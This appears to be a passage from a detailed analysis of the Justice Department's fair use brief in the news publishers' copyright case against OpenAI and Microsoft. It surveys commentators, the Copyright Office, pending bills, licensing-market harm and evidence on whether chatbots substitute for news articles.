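Sag thinks the government should have argued harder on licensing. He grants that collective licensing can work for millions of rights, as ASCAP does for songs, but says it will not extend to the billions involved in training. He says a market is developing for access to particular high-value collections, such as Reddit's. This answers Vivek Shah of Ziff Davis better than the department did, because Shah had used ASCAP as his model. But the argument works best against a duty to license the whole web. The news plaintiffs are suing over about 10.8 million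 works, which is within the range Sag says can be manageable, and a few companies own them. Still, a rule requiring payment for news articles would be hard to confine to owners who are easy to find.

Mike Masnick, who has defended fair use for decades on his technology policy blog, Techdirt, was less pleased to have the government's help. In *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (8 September 2026), he agreed with the department's legal analysis and warned that a ruling against fair use would endanger search engines, book scanning, reverse engineering and the computer analysis of texts for research.

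But Masnick called the national security argument "pretty weak" and unnecessary, since he thinks the fair use analysis stands without the goal of beating foreign rivals. Sag similarly wrote that it would be surprising for a court to cite such policy concerns to justify its reading of the fair use statute, although they might influence a judge without being cited.

Masnick also doubted that the department could persuade anyone. Courts ordinarily presume that government lawyers act properly, but he wrote that this department had lost that presumption by repeatedly filing bad briefs in bad cases. A judge who agrees with the department's reasoning can cite *Bartz* or Sag instead. The department's reputation matters more for claims Judge Stein cannot easily check, such as the warning about national security.

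Masnick most liked the department's argument about competition. He wrote that a ruling against fair use would entrench the biggest AI companies, not punish them as many people hope, because they could afford licences that smaller developers could not. He was especially concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The competition argument helps explain why groups that dislike large technology companies have sided with OpenAI. But it is a prediction about licence prices, and Masnick gives no more evidence for it than the department did.

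### The Wikimedia Foundation on training and retrieval

The Wikimedia Foundation sided with OpenAI on training and with the publishers on the reproduction of fetched pages in answers. It feared that an extreme decision in either direction could threaten the open web, according to *The Wikimedia Foundation weighs in on the NYT's case against OpenAI* (Bonk, 2026). Wikipedia benefits from generous fair use because volunteers build it from other people's published work. But its articles are free to copy only with credit and under the same open licence, and a chatbot that repeats a fetched passage may provide neither.

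Retrieval differs from training because it can show readers an article's wording, which training by itself does not do. The system copies passages from a fetched page into the prompt beside the user's question, so its answer can repeat their wording to a person who might otherwise have opened the page. Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, reports the foundation's concern that retrieval disturbs "the flow of information between human authors and audiences".

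Retrieval may matter more to news publishers than the dispute over training. Training data doesn't cover events that happened after it was collected, so a chatbot needs retrieval to answer questions about this morning's news. A developer may pay once, or never, to train on an archive, but retrieval happens repeatedly. If each reproduced article needs permission, a publisher has something to sell for as long as it keeps reporting. If Judge Stein ruled for OpenAI on training and for the publishers on retrieval, the publishers would lose a claim to payment for their past work but keep one for their current work.

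The Wikimedia position has limits as a basis for licensing, however. Copyright does not protect facts, so a chatbot that fetched an article and reported the facts in different words would be harder to challenge than one that repeated whole passages, even if the reader had no more reason to visit the publisher's site. The Wikimedia Foundation is also not asking for what the Times wants. OpenAI could satisfy Wikipedia's licence at little cost with credit and the right terms, whereas a newspaper that reserves all its rights would want a fee.

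The foundation also disagrees with the publishers about scraping. Rijo reports that, in the foundation's view, a developer that merely copies a web page has not yet "used" the work in the sense that matters to copyright law. The news plaintiffs want to hold OpenAI liable for acquiring their articles. If the judge adopted Wikimedia's whole position, publishers could challenge what a chatbot shows its users but would have no copyright claim over scraping or training.

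OpenAI has at times made a similar distinction between training and display. In February 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended training on news articles as fair use but said that when ChatGPT displays a quotation from an article, the company wants to explore "new business models with creators", according to Bizz Buzz's *Defends AI use of copyright news content* (2026). He did not say that OpenAI was obliged to pay, and a new business model need not involve a fee.

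OpenAI also says it pioneered ways for website owners to state whether its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, may use their content for search results or training. Publishers usually state such preferences in a file called robots.txt. Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had unlawfully circumvented its robots.txt instructions, but the court dismissed the claim because such instructions are "merely requests" and do not effectively control access, Kang reports. So a publisher that wants to charge for retrieval can't rely on robots.txt to block crawlers that ignore it, and may have to put its articles behind a login or paywall.

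## How far does the brief influence the court, other agencies and Congress?

The Justice Department's brief can persuade Judge Stein but does not bind him, and the same is true of the dozens of amicus briefs in the case. He must follow statutes and the decisions of the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court above him. Fischer and Flynn point out, however, that statements of interest can carry significant weight.

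### How a judge might weigh the brief

Congress wrote the four fair use factors into the Copyright Act, left judges to apply them, and gave no agency the power to make rules on fair use. The Justice Department prosecutes criminal copyright infringement but does not administer the Act, and even an agency that did would have limited authority on fair use. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may consult an agency's view. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), that view carries more weight if the agency considered the question carefully, reasoned well and stayed consistent.

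Courts use the *Skidmore* test for agencies interpreting the laws they administer, so it applies to the Justice Department only by analogy, but its criteria are sensible for judging any outside opinion. The brief is strongest on reasoning. Even Mike Masnick, who thinks the department has lost the trust courts usually give government lawyers, agrees with its analysis of fair use. The brief is weaker on care, because the department filed it before the parties had submitted their evidence. Its consistency with other government views is mixed, since the White House shares the department's view of training but the Copyright Office does not.

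The government's support does not guarantee that a party will win a fair use case. In *Google v. Oracle*, now the department's main precedent, the government supported Oracle, but the Supreme Court ruled for Google. In *Warhol*, the government supported the photographer, Lynn Goldsmith, who won. Two cases are too few to show how often courts agree with the government.

The department can give Judge Stein the government's view of the national interest, whereas OpenAI's own lawyers can explain *Google v. Oracle* to him. Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026) quotes the department as telling him that the United States has a "strong interest" in "rejecting any argument" that training on copyrighted texts violates copyright law. Some of this is legally relevant, because the Supreme Court said in *Google v. Oracle* that judges should consider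 the public benefits of copying alongside the harm to the market. But the Court's example was a benefit related to copyright's own purpose, the creation of new work. A tool that helps people write might qualify, but the goal of staying ahead of foreign rivals is much harder to connect to that purpose.

The brief gives the judge no guidance on one of the plaintiffs' main theories, because the department took no position on how OpenAI acquired their articles. In their own motion, the news plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is liable for how it acquired them, often from behind paywalls or in violation of terms of use or industry norms, according to Walter (2026), in *The Justice Department Says Congress Should Decide AI Copyright. It's Already Deciding*. OpenAI must defend this part of the case without the department's support, and losing on it can be expensive. Anthropic, the AI company sued in *Bartz*,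 agreed to pay $1.5 billion over its downloading of pirated books, although the judge had found its training to be fair use.

### Where the case stands

OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations blacked out traffic figures and revenue comparisons in the public versions of their 4 September motions for summary judgment, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. Outsiders therefore can't properly assess the evidence on market harm. OpenAI requests oral argument on the cover of its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

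The news organisations filed their opposition on 23 October. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that they urged the judge not to find fair use and said the technology companies imagine a world in which they can freely copy entire articles. Judge Stein had agreed in March to move the deadline for replies from 16 October to 6 November, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). The Authors Guild says the court had not scheduled a hearing as of 24 November.

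By late September, the case was past discovery, the stage at which the two sides exchange evidence. Alan Walter, a lawyer who advises companies on AI contracts, wrote then that discovery was still under way, but the parties had asked for judgment on the evidence more than three weeks earlier.

In September, Axios expected Judge Stein to decide "in the coming months" whether the case, or key parts of it, should go to trial in 2027. He could rule for either side on fair use, or find that the answer depends on disputed facts, such as whether readers use ChatGPT instead of the Times. A jury might then have to settle those facts. The brief would matter much less at a trial, because the department offered legal argument but no evidence.

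The ruling will affect more publishers than the five in the September motions. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that the judicial panel has conditionally transferred a Mississippi suit by Emmerich Newspapers to Judge Stein, and that another newspaper company, Boone Newsmedia, has sued in the same state. The Congressional Research Service cites a survey that found more than 150 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States. Defendants in all of them can cite the brief, but other judges, like Judge Stein, are free to disregard it.

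### The appeals courts

Walter thinks an appeal is likely whoever wins. The Second Circuit would decide the legal questions afresh, and the government could file an amicus brief there without asking permission. The department's arguments may therefore matter more on appeal than they do before Judge Stein. If the appeals court adopted them, its ruling would bind every federal trial judge in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

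The Second Circuit has already ruled in one OpenAI case since the department filed its brief. On 4 December it revived a lawsuit by the online outlet Raw Story over the removal of copyright information. A judge had dismissed the claim in 2024, but the appeals court found that Raw Story had plausibly shown standing, the real injury a plaintiff needs to sue, and told the lower court to let it amend its complaint. According to Raw Story (2026), reporting on its own victory, the judges agreed that OpenAI's alleged method of extracting text from articles involved unauthorised reproduction, a harm copyright law has traditionally recognised.

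This helps publishers with similar claims, including The Intercept, but the court did not decide whether the copying was fair. A fair use ruling for OpenAI could still defeat these claims, because a publisher has to show that the developer removed the information with reason to know that this would enable or hide infringement. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria rejected such a claim because he had already found Meta's training fair, which left no infringement to hide. OpenAI could make the same argument if Judge Stein accepts the department's view of training.

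In September, the month the department filed its brief, another appeals court ruled that an AI developer had not made fair use of copyrighted material. ROSS Intelligence had copied case summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a competing research tool. Neither that decision, by the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, nor the brief binds Judge Stein. A judge would ordinarily give more weight to an appeals court that had studied the evidence in a dispute than to government lawyers who had not. But the Congressional Research Service thinks the ROSS decision may have limited importance for chatbots, because the tool quoted existing legal opinions rather than writing anything new.

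### The Copyright Office

The Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, registers copyrights and advises Congress on copyright law. On 9 May 2025 it released a "pre-publication version" of a report on AI training, the last in a series based on a study begun almost two years earlier, according to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*. The Office concluded that some training on copyrighted works would be fair use and some would not. It also accepted market dilution, the theory the Justice Department later rejected.

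The department and the Office are closer on general principles than this suggests. The department conceded that fair use depends on the facts of each case, and the Office accepted that some training is fair. They differ on how much a judge can decide before examining those facts. The Office would have Judge Stein look closely at the works, where the copies came from and how the model affects the market. The department thinks the nature of training settles most of the question before he considers those details.

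The Office and the department also partly agree about licensing. The Office expressed reservations about compulsory licences, which let a user copy a work for a set fee without the owner's consent, and about letting developers train on works unless the owners opt out. It thought voluntary licensing was sometimes feasible, noting that developers had trained some AI systems entirely on licensed or public domain works. It therefore recommended letting the licensing market develop "without government intervention" for now. The department likewise opposes having the government impose a general duty to pay through the courts. But their legal views would lead to quite different markets. If some training is unlawful, as the Office believes, a developer that trains without a licence risks losing in court. Most of that risk disappears if the department is right, and developers then have much less reason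 to buy licences.

The department dismissed the Register's opinion in what Albanese called a "curt footnote", saying that her "understanding" did not "warrant deference". It is right in the narrow sense that courts, as the Congressional Research Service explains, may give the Office's expertise some weight but do not have to adopt its reading of the Copyright Act. By the same reasoning, they don't have to adopt the department's reading either, and the department knows less about copyright. Judge Stein should treat both documents as arguments and decide which is stronger. The Office at least published its reasoning after a long study, while the department wrote as an advocate for one outcome.

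The Office's report could still lose some of its standing. President Trump tried to fire the Register, Shira Perlmutter, the day after its release, and she sued to keep her job. The timing suggests the report was the reason, but doesn't prove it. On 10 September 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. barred officials from interfering with her work while her appeal continued, and on 1 October it refused to reconsider, according to Law360's *Mealey's Copyright*. *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?* (Donaldson, 2026) describes her testimony as Register at a Senate oversight hearing in May 2026.

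On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court allowed Perlmutter to stay in office, Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026) reports. The order was temporary, as the headline of CBS News' *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now* indicates. By early October, the administration was again asking the Washington appeals court to let it remove her. It argued that a Supreme Court decision protecting Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, did not entitle Perlmutter to remain in office during her case, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

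When the department told Judge Stein to give Perlmutter's view no deference, she was still the Register, though the government was trying to remove her. If the government succeeds, a new Register could withdraw or rewrite the report, which the Congressional Research Service was still citing as a pre-publication version in November 2026. Judges could still read the old text, but publishers could then no longer present it as the current view of the government's copyright experts.

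### The White House framework

In March 2026, the White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of recommendations to Congress. It wrote that the administration believes training on copyrighted material is lawful but "acknowledges arguments to the contrary exist" and so supports letting the courts decide. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that the White House also asked Congress not to do anything that would affect how judges resolve the fair use question.

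The news plaintiffs told Judge Stein that the department had departed from this framework. That claim is exaggerated on fair use itself. The government can leave a question to the courts and still tell them its view, and the department gave the same answer as the White House. The department did take a firmer tone, however. The White House had mentioned the opposing arguments in the same sentence as its own belief, while the department asked the court to reject them.

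The plaintiffs have a better point about licensing. The White House framework suggested that Congress consider a voluntary licensing or collective rights system, through which owners could negotiate payment from AI companies "without incurring antitrust liability". Competing publishers can break antitrust law by agreeing on a price, so this protection would help them, especially small ones. The department described licence fees as subsidies for old media companies. The two positions are compatible, because the White House suggested a voluntary system and the department objected to a compulsory one. But a publisher who had read only the framework would have expected a brief more favourable to publishers.

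Together, the two documents leave publishers few ways to gain a legal right to payment when their work is used for training. The White House wants Congress to stay out of fair use until the courts have ruled, and the department wants the courts to rule for developers and leave any payment scheme to Congress. If both got their way, publishers would lose in court and then have to ask Congress for a new right, and the White House has so far proposed only a voluntary system.

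### The agencies that did not expect it

Fischer and Flynn reported on 19 September, citing unnamed sources, that the filing surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. The Patent and Trademark Office is legally required to advise the president on intellectual property policy, including copyright. Both offices declined to comment, and the Justice Department did not respond.

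The surprise does not make the brief invalid, since the department speaks for the United States in court and needs no other agency's approval. The White House had already taken the same view of training, so the department was not acting against it. But a judge deciding how much expertise lies behind the brief would want to know whether the government's specialists had helped to write it, and if the report is right, they had not.

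The missing signatures raise a similar doubt. No career antitrust attorneys signed the brief, although the department emphasized competition. Sag and Masnick found the copyright analysis largely sound without the competition argument, so Walter underrates that analysis when he calls the brief "an antitrust argument dressed as a copyright defense". Still, the discussion of market power was the part most likely to need the department's own antitrust specialists. The missing signatures do not show that those specialists disagreed with the brief or that they weren't consulted.

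Fischer and Flynn see the brief as part of a pattern of federal interventions in media cases. In the same week as their report, the department filed a statement of interest supporting Paramount Skydance, a film and television company, against state attorneys general who were trying to block its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. In 2025 it supported an antitrust claim by Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group, against several news outlets. The pattern may make a judge more cautious about the department's motives, but it does not affect whether training is transformative. A judge who rejected a sound argument because of who made it would risk reversal on appeal.

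### Who should decide about payment

The department has a reasonable case that Congress should create any scheme to pay publishers for training. Congress can hold hearings, set rates, treat small publishers differently from large ones and create an office to distribute the money. Judge Stein can only decide the dispute in front of him, and an order to pay the Times would not establish how developers should pay anyone else.

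Walter accepts that this is a defensible view about which branch should make policy. But he objects to the department including it in a filing meant to persuade a judge to settle fair use, on the administration's terms, "before Congress ever touches it". He thinks the department is trying to ensure that Congress never has to act.

Walter's objection is partly unfair, because Judge Stein has to rule on fair use whatever the department says. The Times, which brought the lawsuit, also wants a judge to decide before Congress does. But he is right about the effect. Passing a law is difficult, so whoever wins in court can usually keep the win by persuading Congress to do nothing. If OpenAI wins, publishers will need a new statute to get paid for training, and if the Times wins, developers will need one to avoid paying. By supporting OpenAI in court, the department is also helping to decide which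 side will have to ask Congress for a new law.

### The bills in Congress

In its update of 17 November, the Congressional Research Service listed three proposals that would make developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted material. They are the COPIED Media Act, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, and a discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published on her website. Despite its name, the draft does not follow the administration's view of training. These proposals could do the most to strengthen publishers' claims to payment, but they conflict directly with the White House's request that Congress leave fair use alone.

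Two other bills would help copyright owners find out whether a developer had used their work. One, the TRAIN Act, would let them subpoena training records. Giella reports that two Republican senators, Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and two Democratic senators, Peter Welch and Adam Schiff, introduced it in 2025, and that a Democrat and a Republican introduced it in the House in January 2026. SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the Authors Guild support it.

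The CLEAR Act would make developers report the copyrighted works in their training data to the Copyright Office, which would put the reports in a public database. Schiff and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced it on 10 February 2026, according to the Council for Innovation Promotion (2026), which welcomed the bill. But Brinsa (2026) points out in *AI Copyright Is Three Problems and Your Contract Covers One* that the duty would cover only registered works and sound recordings from before 1972. A publisher's unregistered articles would therefore not appear in the database.

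Disclosure is less useful to publishers if training is fair use. The Times already knows that OpenAI used its articles, and a small newspaper that learned the same about its own articles would have no claim over lawful training. The newspaper could still use disclosed records to check whether a developer had taken articles from behind its paywall or from a pirate site, since the department left both issues open. The TRAIN and CLEAR Acts would therefore still be of some use to publishers if OpenAI won, but neither would create a right to payment.

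None of the five proposals, as the Congressional Research Service describes them, would set up the kind of payment scheme that the department said was for Congress to create. The Service discusses several possible designs, including compulsory licences and collective licensing of the kind used in music. It also says Congress could wait for more court decisions. It cites the department's brief as an example of the argument for fair use, so the brief now appears in lawmakers' own reference material, but there is little sign yet that it has changed any votes.

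### After January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. The bills introduced in the current Congress will lapse when it ends on 3 January, so their supporters will have to reintroduce them. The new majority will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get hearings and votes. This could help the copyright bills, because Schiff has been the senior Democrat on the Senate's intellectual property subcommittee, and Maria Cantwell, the lead sponsor of the COPIED Media Act, has been the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. The chairs could also ask the department why it filed without the Copyright Office, which is part of the legislative branch.

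But the change of party may matter less for copyright than for other AI issues, because creators already had Republican support. In July 2025 Hawley led a Senate hearing on "the AI Industry's Mass Ingestion of Copyrighted Works" and said Congress must step in (McDermott, 2025, *Hawley Says Congress Must Step in to Fix AI Companies’ Mass Theft*). Edward Lee, the law professor whose work the department later cited against market dilution, was one of the witnesses. Republicans controlled both houses for more than a year after that hearing but did not pass a law on AI training.

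Congress may also take up other AI issues before copyright. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan to address "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but warned that regulation might not come quickly.

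President Trump can veto any bill the new Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. He would have an obvious reason to veto a bill that made unlicensed training unlawful, because his administration has told a court that such training is lawful. A disclosure bill would contradict the brief less directly and probably has a better chance. The voluntary collective licensing that the White House suggested probably does too, although developers would have little reason to join if they could train for free. Even a stronger law would probably apply only to future training, so the courts would still decide on payment for articles already used to train OpenAI's models.

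## Can lost licence fees count as harm in a fair use case?

Publishers' claim to training fees rests largely on whether lost licence fees count as harm under the fourth fair use factor, market effect. The news plaintiffs say that OpenAI and Microsoft harmed them by not paying what they could have charged for training. If a judge accepts this theory, known as licensing-market harm, a publisher can show harm even when no reader has given up a subscription. But a publisher loses a fee only if it was entitled to one, which the court has to decide.

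### The circularity problem

Suppose a developer trains on a newspaper's archive without paying, and the newspaper says it lost a $1 million licence fee. The developer replies that training is fair use, so it needed no permission. To test that reply, the judge looks for harm to the newspaper's market, and the newspaper offers the unpaid fee as evidence. But the newspaper could have charged the fee only if the developer needed permission, which it did only if the training was not fair use. Counting the fee as harm therefore assumes that the training was not fair use, which is what the newspaper is trying to prove.

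If every lost licence fee counted as harm, no use would be fair, not even a critic's quotation from a novel, because the copier could always have paid. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, a 1994 case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court said that nobody needs permission for a use that is otherwise fair. In *Google v. Oracle*, it warned that counting lost fees as harm risked circularity.

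The opposite danger is that if judges ignore lost fees wherever nobody pays them yet, copiers will have no reason to start paying, and a market may never form.

### How the Second Circuit limits the problem

The Second Circuit dealt with both dangers in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). Scientists at the oil company had photocopied journal articles for their own files. By then a company could pay for such copying through the Copyright Clearance Center. The majority held that lost licence fees can count, but only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". It reasoned that copying is less fair when the copier has a ready way to pay, and that this was not circular as long as the existence of a licence did not decide the case by itself. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented. He thought the reasoning was still circular, because the market would not take shape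 until courts rejected the fair use defence.

Texaco's scientists used the articles much as any subscriber would. The Second Circuit treated lost fees differently in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), in which a publisher had printed small reproductions of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead after failing to agree a fee with the posters' owner. The court found this use transformative and held that an owner cannot claim fees lost in a transformative market, even if it has begun selling licences there.

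Under *Bill Graham*, whether lost fees count as harm depends heavily on the first factor, the purpose of the copying. For licensing, the most important part of the Justice Department's brief may therefore be its claim that training is "exceedingly transformative", because a judge who accepts that claim can reject lost training fees as harm without examining any licensing contracts.

*Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) is more helpful to publishers. TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and let paying clients search the recordings by keyword and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The Second Circuit called the viewing service somewhat transformative but still ruled against it, largely because TVEyes had deprived Fox of licensing revenue. Clients' willingness to pay TVEyes showed that the clips had a market. So an owner can still have a claim to a fee when a use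 is partly transformative.

But TVEyes delivered clips of Fox's own broadcasts to its clients, and Fox did not challenge the search function on appeal. Training is closer to the search function because it does not by itself show anyone an article. A chatbot that fetches a news story and repeats long passages is closer to the clips, so *TVEyes* is stronger support for a fee for that kind of retrieval than for a fee for training.

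### What judges have said about AI training licences

In June 2025, two federal judges in California rejected the argument that lost fees for training licences count as harm. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup accepted that a market for training licences might develop but wrote that it was "not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit". In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria called the existence of such a market irrelevant, because it was "not one that the plaintiffs are legally entitled to monopolize".

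Both judges decided the point as a matter of law, so better evidence of licensing deals would not have changed the result on it. The Times replies that the California authors failed to show competition from AI outputs. That may distinguish the rulings on substitution, but it doesn't answer their reasoning on lost fees. To overcome that reasoning, the Times has to persuade Judge Stein that the Second Circuit's test is more favourable to copyright owners, and *Texaco* and *TVEyes* give it a respectable argument.

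In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, by contrast, Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, ruled in February 2025 that ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of Westlaw's case summaries. He counted the effect on a potential market for AI training data. MLRC's *Judge Grants Summary Judgment Against Fair Use Defense in AI Context* (2025) predicted that plaintiffs suing OpenAI would certainly cite this. The Third Circuit also ruled against ROSS on fair use in September 2026.

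*Ross* conflicts with the California rulings less than it seems to. Judge Bibas found that ROSS's use was not transformative because ROSS had copied Westlaw's material to build a rival product, whereas Judges Alsup and Chhabria found training highly transformative. Under *Bill Graham*, that difference alone could explain why lost fees counted in *Ross* but not in the California cases. A newspaper publisher relying on *Ross* has to show that ChatGPT competes with its newspaper as ROSS competed with Westlaw.

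### The arguments over training fees in the OpenAI case

In its motion against the book authors, OpenAI (2026) argues that counting lost training fees as harm is circular, relying on *Bill Graham*, *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. It also argues that the authors would fail even the *Texaco* test, because no sensible market for training licences could exist. Its models train on hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of tokens, which are words and parts of words. Any one book is a tiny part of that, so OpenAI says negotiating a licence would cost far more than the book adds. The company cites *White v. West*, a 2014 New York case in which a judge found no market for licensing lawyers' court papers because the transaction costs would be too high.

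That argument is much weaker against a newspaper. The Times alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles, according to PPC Land, and a single contract could cover all of them. Every $10,000 spent on lawyers to negotiate it would add about 0.17 cents per article. OpenAI could still say that the whole archive adds little to a model trained on trillions of tokens, but that would justify a low price rather than show that there is no market.

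The Authors Guild (2026) and its fellow plaintiffs say in their own motion that OpenAI deprived them of payment from an "Existing Licensing Market". The news plaintiffs likewise point to developers that already buy licences. OpenAI anticipated this argument in a footnote, writing that its commercial partnerships do not change the analysis and that it would respond to the point "in due course".

David Buttle, who founded the publisher licensing coalition Spur, thinks the defendants have already answered this question. "The defendants' own conduct establishes that the content has a market price," he told Digiday, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*. Digiday also reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had priced content and exchanged it with each other. A price between two partners is good evidence that the copies were valuable for building AI, but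 weaker evidence that either partner owed the publisher anything, because people pay for many things that copyright does not cover, such as the work of collecting and cleaning data.

Developers can say that they signed with publishers to avoid being sued, and precedent gives them some support. The rap group in *Campbell* had asked for permission before releasing its parody, and the Supreme Court said the group might have asked only in a good-faith effort to avoid litigation. In *Bill Graham*, the publisher had paid for other images in the same book, and the Second Circuit did not count those payments against its fair use defence. OpenAI's contracts are therefore not an admission that it needed them.

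Lost licence fees can still count as harm when companies buy licences to avoid lawsuits, because a copyright licence is essentially a promise not to sue. Companies that paid the Copyright Clearance Center before *Texaco* also had lawsuits in mind, and the Second Circuit counted those fees.

A more useful test is what a developer would still pay if it knew that training was lawful. It would probably still pay for articles behind a paywall, a fast feed of new stories or the right to display long passages. It would have little reason to pay to train on pages it could lawfully copy from the open web. If a contract covers training and other rights for one sum, it doesn't show how much, if anything, the buyer paid for training. The dates of OpenAI's deals don't settle that question either. OpenAI signed with the Associated Press and Axel Springer before the Times sued, but book authors had already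 begun suing AI developers, so the company had reason to worry about the law.

The publishers' best evidence may be a much older licence. PPC Land reports that OpenAI obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a collection of more than 1.8 million articles published from 1987 to 2007, from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies text to language researchers. The user licence allowed only non-commercial education, research and technology development in linguistics. The Times had thus licensed its archive to developers of language technology long before anyone could have bought a licence to avoid or settle a dispute over ChatGPT. However, this does not show what a commercial licence would have cost, or that companies would have bought one.

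### Direct substitution

Publishers could also gain the right to charge for training without winning the argument about fees. If Judge Stein finds training unfair because it harmed the publishers' market in some other way, developers will need permission, and publishers can set a price for it. Jason Kint, who runs Digital Content Next, observes in *AI’s promise does not justify using any means to build it* (2026) that the news plaintiffs therefore began their legal argument with substitution, the claim that chatbots take the place of their articles.

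Substitution counts under the fourth factor only if it comes from an article's protected expression. In *Authors Guild v. Google*, the Second Circuit considered a reader who finds a historical date in a search excerpt, so never buys the book. The author loses a sale but has no claim, because copyright doesn't protect the date. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) applies this to news, arguing that the plaintiffs cannot stop ChatGPT from telling users how the stock market closed. It also quotes Judge Stein's own earlier ruling that works are not substantially similar when they share only facts and ideas.

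There is little evidence that the models copy the expression of articles used to train them. OpenAI says the plaintiffs' own experts found verbatim copying in at most 0.00011 per cent of the ChatGPT conversations they examined, close to its own expert's figure. Some of those experts also tried to force the models to reproduce articles, using more than 250 million prompts and technical settings that ordinary users don't have. They recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 per cent of the works, and on average less than 4.4 per cent of each of those, or under 44 words of a 1,000-word article. In *Authors Guild v. Google*, the plaintiffs' researchers had assembled 16 per cent of a book, and Google still won. These counts leave out close summaries, but a summary that repeats only the facts is lawful.

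The two sides also disagree about whether the plaintiffs lost readers to ChatGPT. Avi Goldfarb, an economist hired by OpenAI, examined data on individual users and found that starting to use ChatGPT did not affect their visits to the plaintiffs' sites. OpenAI adds that the Times has more revenue and subscribers than before ChatGPT. Kint replies that company-wide growth cannot disprove harm from the use of particular articles. He is right, since the Times might have grown faster without ChatGPT. But his objection does not refute Goldfarb's study, which measured individual readers' visits.

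OpenAI stresses that the plaintiffs have produced no comparable study. The plaintiffs answer that fair use is a defence, so the defendants must prove the absence of harm to both existing and potential markets. The Second Circuit supported that view in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024). The publishers in that case had no data showing lost sales, and the Archive's experts said no sales had been lost, but the court still found harm from the free lending of scanned books. However, harm is easier to infer from the Archive's lending of complete copies than from a chatbot that writes its own sentences.

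Most of the news plaintiffs' evidence is redacted. PPC Land reports that Microsoft recorded lower click-through rates to their sites from Copilot than from ordinary Bing search, but the public cannot see the size of the drop. A public figure from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, shows that by June 2025 OpenAI was collecting 1,500 pages for each visitor it sent back, compared with 18 for Google. OpenAI therefore sends publishers little traffic relative to the pages it collects, but the ratio does not show that publishers lost readers they would otherwise have had.

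The age of the articles weakens the Times's claim of lost readers but makes its claim of lost licence fees more important to it. Over 95 per cent of the Times works in the case appeared before OpenAI existed, and two-thirds before 1981. OpenAI reasonably argues that people don't stop reading today's paper because a chatbot can answer questions about 1975. But an old archive has few other buyers, so an AI developer may be the most valuable customer it will ever have.

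Retrieval is a better example of substitution because the system uses current articles to answer current questions. Bloomberg Government's *AI Fair-Use Ruling Lays First Marker as OpenAI, Meta Cases Loom* cites law professor Justin Hughes, who says a judge may consider which companies license OpenAI's models, since some could use them to compete with publishers. OpenAI says that over 96 per cent of the copies the plaintiffs attribute to its browsing tool were only short excerpts from Bing's search results. It also argues that publishers gave an implied licence if they knew how to block the tool and didn't, so it owed them nothing for copies made before they blocked it. PayAuthors reports that the plaintiffs reject this, saying that copyright is not an "opt out" system and that they objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing.

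The publishers have asked for judgment on retrieval and outputs only against Microsoft, because the court has not yet resolved a sanctions motion that affects those claims against OpenAI. But OpenAI has asked for judgment in its own favour on retrieval. So the most the publishers can probably do against OpenAI in this round, on their better argument about substitution, is avoid losing.

### The unsealed documents

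Documents that became public on 17 September gave the publishers evidence of what people inside the two companies expected. *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'* (Katz, 2026) reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that AI products were an "existential threat" to publishers. *New revelations in human & AI 'Fair Use' data tug of war* (Parekh, 2026) dates that memo to June 2023. In February 2024 Turley wrote that the products "are largely substitutive, period" and would become more so as they improved. An OpenAI engineer had predicted in February 2023 that users would not click on links "no matter how prominently" the company showed them.

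Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged in testimony that people can get information from chatbots without visiting the source. The company's lead counsel had described this as an advantage. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) quotes a passage in the publishers' motion that describes chatbots as "actually designed to answer your question".

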